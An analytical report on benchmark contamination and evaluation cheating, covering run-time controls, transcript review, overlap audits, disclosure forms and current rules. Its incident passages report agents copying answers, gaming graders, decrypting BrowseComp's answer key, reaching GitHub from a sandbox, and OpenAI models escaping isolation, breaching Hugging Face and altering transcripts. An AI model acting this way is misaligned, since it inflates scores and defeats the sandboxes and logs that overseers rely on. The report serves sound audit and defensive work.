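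CAISI's agents had internet access mainly to install software, and they seldom used it to copy answers. On Cybench, GPT-5 used online write-ups to solve challenges three times, and o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 solved two of 498 tasks after reading a newer version of the project's code. Hamin and Edelman, who introduced CAISI's findings, put the rates at 0.3% of all logs for Cybench and 0.1% for SWE-bench Verified, and call both lower bounds. The SWE-bench Verified rate is an average over five models, with 0.4% for o3 and zero for the other four, so the copying slightly distorts comparisons between o3 and the others.

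Hamin and Edelman separately count grader gaming, in which a model exploits the scoring software without learning the answer, for example by crashing a server that it was supposed to break into through a particular flaw. Models succeeded this way in 4.8% of the logs on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark. A run with no contamination can therefore still have an inflated score.

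### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web, so an evaluator can't cut off network access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 originally reported that the model scored 83.97% on the benchmark as a single agent and 86.81% as a team of agents. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered both scores after an improved detection pipeline found answers that the model had taken from benchmark materials on the web.

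| Set-up | Cases found | Correction | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 3 | Marked as wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Several agents | 11 | Rerun with the leaks blocked; 8 still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |

The two corrections are the same size by coincidence. Marking an answer as wrong assumes that the model would have failed without the leak. If Anthropic had marked the answers wrong in all 11 cases, the multi-agent score would have fallen to 85.94%. The rerun showed that the model could solve most of those problems properly, so the single-agent correction is probably too harsh.

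In two of the 11 cases, the model found the answers by working out which test it was taking. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that after long, fruitless searches, the model began to suspect that the question came from a benchmark. It identified BrowseComp, found a published copy of the encrypted answers and decrypted them. It checked one answer with an ordinary search before submitting it and submitted the other directly. It tried the same approach on 16 other problems and failed. In four cases, the model abandoned the real search to look for the benchmark and never gave a usable answer, so looking for the answer key can also lower a score.

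The 11 cases with several agents amount to 0.87% of the benchmark's 1,266 problems, and the 3 cases with one agent amount to 0.24%. Using more agents may create more chances to come across a leak, but there are too few cases to establish that. If each case had been equally likely in either set-up, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would happen about 6% of the time. The single-agent figure also counts only cases that Anthropic's first pipeline had missed.

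Anthropic doesn't regard the behaviour as a safety failure, because it hadn't restricted how the model could search, but that makes no difference to the score. CAISI's *Background* explains that a measurement depends on whether the solution defeats the evaluator's purpose, whatever the model understood the rules to be.

### When the isolation fails

Closing the network is the obvious remedy for tests that don't need the web, but evaluators can wrongly believe they have closed it. The security company Frontier Security tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in an environment it expected to prevent outside access. According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, the model found it could reach GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's official repository and searched it for solutions.

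Isolation can also fail because a model breaks it. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) first reported that the models had obtained test solutions there, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the models seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer in another way.

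### What an auditor can inspect

An auditor can examine the controls on a run without seeing any training data. The auditor should first check that the network rules list what the agent may reach and forbid everything else. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes its current policy of running coding tests fully offline and letting agents in cybersecurity tests install packages and visit approved sites. Even a short list can leave a gap. In CAISI's earlier tests, o3 used an ordinary package installer to get a newer version of a project, which contained the fix it was supposed to write. The Kimi K3 case is a reason to also test the rules by trying to reach forbidden addresses from inside the environment.

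Before the test, the auditor can search the environment image (a saved copy of all the files the agent starts with) for the official answers and for commits dated after the bug report. The auditor can then use a hash of the image to confirm that the evaluator used the same files in the run behind the published score.

Transcripts show what the agent did with its access if they include every search query and command it ran and every page it read. They can also reveal unrecorded differences in how evaluators run a benchmark. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify either. Public transcripts on the SWE-bench leaderboard let outsiders assess how much the version-history leak had affected past results. If the questions are private, an evaluator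 can share transcripts for a representative sample.

If an agent may have escaped its environment, the auditor can't rely on the transcript alone. METR found that agents in the July incident had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The auditor also needs boundary logs, which record every connection into and out of the environment and are kept on a machine the agent can't reach. Under Angulo and colleagues' disclosure rules, a run with the network off and its transcripts reviewed still counts as "unknown" if nobody monitored the boundary. The rules give no credit for telling the model not to look up answers, since that relies on the model to obey.

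These checks are harder when a closed model uses its developer's own search tool, because the developer's servers fetch the pages and the evaluator sees only what the developer chooses to return. Han and colleagues ran their blocking experiments on Perplexity's agents partly because the other companies' public interfaces gave too little control over sources.

### Why block lists and later review miss cases

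When a test requires web access, evaluators often block the sites known to host the answers. But anyone can copy a benchmark to a new address, and the questions may have originally come from the web. Wang and colleagues point to forums, question banks and educational sites that a search for dataset hosts would miss. Han and colleagues found that blocking Hugging Face lowered overall scores only modestly, and most of the benefit of web access remained. They also tried limiting searches to pages from before the benchmark's release, but the filter relied on each page's recorded date, so pages without dates could get through.

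Longer lists of suspicious addresses also catch many harmless pages. On MedXpertQA, such addresses turned up for 994 questions, but the agent found the answer to only 23 of them. Blocking every dataset host and exam site would have removed some useful sources along with the leaks.

Auditors can find leaks at addresses nobody had listed by reviewing transcripts afterwards, but such cases are rare. If 0.3% of logs contain a copied solution, as in CAISI's Cybench tests, an auditor who reads 50 at random has a 14% chance of seeing at least one. For a 95% chance, they would need to read about 1,000.

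Evaluators therefore use language models as reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which several models read each transcript alongside the official solution and rate their confidence that the agent cheated from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people confirmed each successful case of cheating. Such human checks remove false alarms but don't find cases the models missed.

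Wang and colleagues compared their automatic detector with human labels on Medbullets, where it found 83% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms. On MedQA, people checked only the cases the detector had flagged, so the number it missed is unknown. Anthropic's first pipeline also missed cases on Humanity's Last Exam. In February 2026, the company found three more and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

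As with overlap searches, an auditor can estimate how much a review misses by planting examples, here transcripts in which an agent has deliberately looked up the answer. If the reviewers catch 50 of 60 planted transcripts, the true number of cases is probably about a fifth higher than the number they flag. This estimate assumes that real cases are as easy to spot as the planted ones, so it would be too low for an agent that hides what it is doing.

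## What an auditor could require, and whether auditors would agree

Filter logs, matched questions and planted transcripts help an auditor only if the auditor can require them. The table states each safeguard as a requirement, and its last column gives the claims the evidence can support: that a control exists, that someone used it for this model or test, and that contamination didn't inflate the score.

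| Safeguard | Evidence to demand | Access needed | Procedure | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | List of everyone who has had the items, funding terms, dated hash | Owner's records | Match the hash and inspect a random sample of items | Exists, used |
| Unseen questions | Both scores, and how the owner wrote or drew the items | Answers | Score both sets and report the gap with its interval | Score |
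| Canary filter | Log for every dataset | Staff and logs | Run planted documents through the filter | Exists; used, if the logs are accurate |
| Planted answers | Hash of the phrases and answers, dated before testing | Answers | Count the matches | None, but can show that a filter failed |
| Overlap search | Code, thresholds and results for each item | Supervised access to training data | Run the auditor's own search, with planted copies | Exists, used; limits inflation |
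| Recitation | Prompts, replies and the rate on recent control items | Answers | Ask for details that the model couldn't infer | None, but can show that a filter failed |
| Statistical test | Result, reference set and smallest leak it would find | Log-probabilities | Run the test and state an upper limit on exposure | Limits inflation, on assumptions |
| Training record | Hashed entry for every dataset, linked to the weights | Training data, staff and logs | Compare token totals and retrain sampled segments | Used |
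| Run-time controls | Environment files, network rules, transcripts, boundary logs | Evaluator's records | Try forbidden addresses and plant transcripts of cheating | Exists, used; score, for answers found during the test |

Each requirement also needs a pass mark that the auditor sets before seeing the evidence. If the auditor only requires the developer to search for overlap, a badly built search that finds nothing will pass. A better rule might require the search to find 95% of planted exact copies and 70% of edited ones. For a comparison of scores, the auditor could require the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the gap to be below 5 points. At 80% accuracy, meeting this limit takes about 500 questions in each set, even if the measured gap is zero.

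### What current rules ask for

The main official texts on AI evaluation give contamination little space, and most of them are voluntary. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on choosing, running and reporting automated benchmark tests. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary, invites comments until 31 March, and doesn't mention contamination.

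*Best Practice* (2026), later guidance that builds on the draft, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. It advises third-party evaluators to consider contamination when they choose a benchmark, and notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk. During the test, they should turn off internet access unless the task needs it, scan transcripts for cheating and check the scanner against human labels. The guidance doesn't suggest asking the developer for evidence of decontamination. It also leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, so evaluators who suspect contamination get no advice on what to say about the score.

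One of the guidance's recommendations makes small leaks harder to detect. To avoid tuning prompts on the questions they report, evaluators should first set aside 20 to 30% of the items for the final score. On a 500-item benchmark, that leaves 100 to 150 items, which at 80% accuracy raises the score's margin of error from 3.5 points to between 6 and 8. The guidance describes these percentages as a rule of thumb, and an auditor who doesn't need to tune anything can use the whole set.

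The EU's AI Act is binding, but the training-data disclosures it requires are too coarse to show whether a typical benchmark was in the data. The Act's Code of Practice is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show compliance with the Act in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers, including access to models, start on 2 August 2026. The Code's chairs expected the part for the most advanced models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, to apply to only 5 to 15 developers.

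Developers that sign this chapter commit to evaluations with "internal validity". The chapter's glossary lists ways to demonstrate it, including keeping test data out of training, for example by respecting canary strings. These are only examples, so a developer could offer other evidence. The commitments on outside evaluators are more useful to an auditor. Developers agree to provide relevant training data and test sets "as appropriate", and not to store or analyse an evaluator's prompts without permission. If developers handle prompts as agreed, an evaluator can test a closed model without giving away the questions.

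These commitments apply to full assessments of severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They don't cover a mathematics score reported in a product launch, and they exempt lighter automated tests during development.

Contamination could also weaken one of the chapter's own rules. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its new model counts as no riskier than an older "safe reference model", and one condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. Suppose the older model would have scored 50% without contamination, but leaked test items raised its score to 55%. An uncontaminated new model that scores 54% would meet this condition despite being more capable.

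A second NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), provides a default template for describing a model. The template recommends references to the training and evaluation datasets, makes information on third-party evaluation optional and has no field for overlap between training and evaluation data. The draft is voluntary and describes only what a document needs in order to conform. However, it lets anyone write a "profile" that adds fields or makes existing ones compulsory, so a group of benchmark owners could write one that requires overlap results for every reported score.

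*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four grades of audit, which have no legal force. The higher grades include samples of training data, and their usefulness would depend on the size of the samples. If 3 of 400 training files contain copies of a benchmark and the auditor inspects 20 files chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes any of the three is only 14%.

### A disclosure form and its trial

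Angulo and colleagues propose a short form that whoever reports a score would publish with it. It has four fields:

- scores for each part of the benchmark, such as each subject
- the elicitation budget, meaning the software around the model, the number of attempts and the computing allowed
- the status of each of the five routes to contamination (controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable)
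- whether anyone can generate new items from a published procedure

An entry of "unknown" should come with a reason: nobody could verify it, nobody checked, or the information is confidential. This lets readers tell whether a developer is withholding its training data or an outside evaluator never had it. The form is still a self-report, and Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that it can't prevent false claims, although it makes missing ones easy to notice.

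To test whether outsiders could apply the form's categories consistently, two coders who had not helped design it read 41 documents: 12 system cards, 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party reports. For the first capability score in each document, they marked each of the five routes and the other three fields as fully reported, partly reported, not reported or not applicable.

The measure of agreement was kappa, which shows how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

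$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for a near miss, such as when one coder chooses "fully" and the other "partly". On average, the coders' weighted agreement was 0.759, and chance would have produced 0.693, so kappa is 0.066/0.307, or 0.21. Across the eight judgments, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. These figures come from the 29 documents that both coders included after a pilot round.

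Some of the low kappa values are misleading. On derivative contamination, the coders gave the same answer for 79% of documents, but kappa was 0.00 because almost every answer was "not at all". When one answer is that common, coders would often agree by chance, so kappa can be low even when they usually agree. This doesn't explain the results for acquired contamination, where the coders agreed on only 55% of documents, or for scores by subject or other part, where they agreed on 45%.

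This much disagreement would be a serious problem for a compulsory requirement, because the result would depend on which auditor the developer hired. When Angulo and colleagues reduced the rating scale to "fully reported" or not, the coders still disagreed on 22% of judgments. If a developer had to satisfy all eight requirements and the disagreements were independent, two auditors who disagreed at that rate would reach the same eight verdicts only 14% of the time.

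The coders disagreed mostly about where one category ended and another began. In eleven documents, one coder accepted the description of the test software and the other found it missing. An adjudicator rated all eleven "partly". Of the 18 remaining disagreements on acquired contamination, ten were about whether the question applied. Angulo and colleagues have since replaced the prose test with a decision rule, but nobody has tested the rule. It changes the entry for acquired contamination in their worked example from "controlled" to "unknown".

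Auditors should agree more often if they are asked for smaller judgments. In their audit of agent set-ups, Yang and colleagues had two people answer narrow factual questions, such as whether the solutions were public, and then derived the overall rating by a fixed rule. The two agreed on 77% of the answers, though both were co-authors of the study and knew the scheme well. A contamination requirement could similarly have auditors check whether the log shows a filter run for each reinforcement learning dataset, rather than judge whether the developer's controls were adequate.

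The trial is also a limited guide to real audits. It used one pair of coders, who had to infer everything from published text, while an auditor can ask the developer what it did. Its estimates are imprecise, with a kappa for scores by part of the benchmark of 0.18 and an interval from −0.12 to 0.47.

After adjudication, 38 documents remained. Only 13% fully reported the elicitation budget, although 92% mentioned some part of it, so the reporting rate depends heavily on how strict the requirement is. Five percent fully reported controls on direct contamination, and no document addressed all five routes. None of the 12 system cards mentioned direct contamination controls for the score in question. That probably understates what developers disclose, because a card that describes its filter only for other benchmarks counts as not mentioning them.

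### One audit with three levels of access

Suppose a developer reports a score of 84% on a public benchmark of 500 items and states that it removes benchmark questions from its training data. The auditor can only send questions and read answers, but has 100 fresh items written to the same instructions. The model gets 420 of the public items right and 80 of the fresh ones. The gap is 4 points, with a 95% interval from −4.5 to 12.5. The strongest opinion that this evidence allows is something like:

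> The model scored 4 points higher on the public items than on 100 new ones. If the two sets are equally difficult, earlier exposure to the public items raised its score on them by at most about 12 points, and possibly not at all. The auditor did not test the developer's statement about its training data and gives no opinion on it.

With so few fresh items, the true gap would have to be about 12 points for the auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Finding a problem can be easier than ruling one out. If the model had got only 60 of the fresh items right, the gap would be 24 points, with a margin of error of 10 points. The auditor could then report strong evidence of inflation with the same access, provided the fresh items weren't much harder.

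Now suppose the provider also reveals log-probabilities, and the public items look no more familiar to the model than the fresh ones. The small reference set again limits the conclusion, because 500 public and 100 fresh items have an effective sample size of only 83. At an efficacy of 0.5, the upper limit on exposure is 36% of the items. If the model would have got 80% of the exposed items right anyway, exposure could have raised its accuracy on them by at most 20 points, so the most it could have added to the score is 36% of 20, or about 7 points. The auditor can add a sentence:

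> If the test's efficacy is at least 0.5, fewer than 36% of the items were in the training data. The auditor could not check the test's efficacy on this model.

At an efficacy of 0.2, the limit would be 90%, which is hardly worth reporting. The auditor still has no opinion on the filter. If the benchmark's owner had shuffled the items before release, the auditor could also run the ordering test, which needs no reference set.

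Finally, suppose the developer lets the auditor run a search on the developer's machines while the developer's staff watch. The auditor first plants 60 exact copies, 60 edited copies and 60 paraphrases of questions other than the test items. The search finds all 60 exact copies, 45 of the edited copies and 6 of the paraphrases. It also finds exact copies of 12 real test items, edited copies of 9 and paraphrases of 2. All 23 are in a set of reinforcement learning problems, and the logs show that the developer never filtered that set.

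Allowing for the copies that the search misses, the auditor estimates that 12 + 9/0.75 + 2/0.10 = 44 items leaked, or 8.8% of the benchmark. If the model would have got 80% of them right anyway, they added at most 1.8 points. The opinion becomes:

> The developer ran its contamination filter on the pretraining and fine-tuning data it listed for this model. It did not filter the reinforcement learning problems, which contained copies of at least 23 test items. The auditor estimates that about 44 items leaked and that they added less than 2 points to the score, if the leaked items were no harder than the rest. This opinion does not cover data the developer left off its list.

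The estimate of 44 is rough because nearly half of it comes from two paraphrases. Based on the trial with planted copies, the search could be finding anywhere from 5% to 20% of paraphrases. At 5%, the total would be about 64 items, and contamination could have inflated the score by at most 2.6 points. The developer's statement was therefore partly wrong, but the score was nearly right. An auditor with only the answers could not have established either of these findings.

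### The dispute over data access

Auditors have a reason to demand access, because some claims can't be checked without it. Outsiders found copies of ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's training data and GPQA questions in Soofi S's because both developers had published the files. If "unknown" entries accumulated on Angulo and colleagues' form, they would show where developers need to provide assurances.

Developers have several reasons to resist. Amironesei and Dunietz say that documentation affects staff time, release speed, proprietary information and privacy, and that some evaluation details can help malicious users. Their draft lets a developer that can't disclose a dataset describe only its important characteristics, as far as this suits the developer's objectives. The EU's Code also preserves commercial confidentiality and requires outside evaluators who need confidential information to agree to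 protect it.

The trade-secret objection is much stronger against some requests than others. A developer's choice of sources and the proportions it mixes them in may be among its most valuable secrets. An overlap search doesn't have to reveal them, because it can return only the matching test items and a code number for each dataset. But checking that the developer left nothing out requires a full list of datasets and their sizes. A developer could reasonably accept the search and withhold the list, though the auditor would then have to say that the search may have missed whole datasets.

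Privacy is manageable for the same reason. An auditor who receives only match counts doesn't see anyone's messages. Someone has to read possible paraphrases to judge them, but there should be few enough for the developer's staff to remove personal details first. Copyright may be harder, since a record that lets an auditor see where a test item came from could also help a publisher show that the developer copied its books.

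Auditing the training data takes a modest amount of computing. Ten trillion tokens come to roughly 40 terabytes of text, and one pass through it can check hundreds of benchmarks. Staff time and delay probably matter more. Under the EU's Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks, which is a long time for a company about to release a model. The audit could start before training ends, since much of the data is ready by then.

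Independent testing on secret questions avoids part of the dispute. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme of standardised evaluations on blind datasets. A developer could submit its model without giving access to its training data. The score would be more trustworthy, but the evaluation wouldn't test the developer's claims about its filters.

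It seems fair for an auditor's access to depend on what the developer claims. A developer that publishes only a score could keep its data closed and submit to a comparison on several hundred unseen questions. One that cites decontamination as a reason to trust the score should let an auditor test the filter and search the data under supervision. If it refuses, the form's entry for direct contamination should be "unknown", with "withheld" as the reason.
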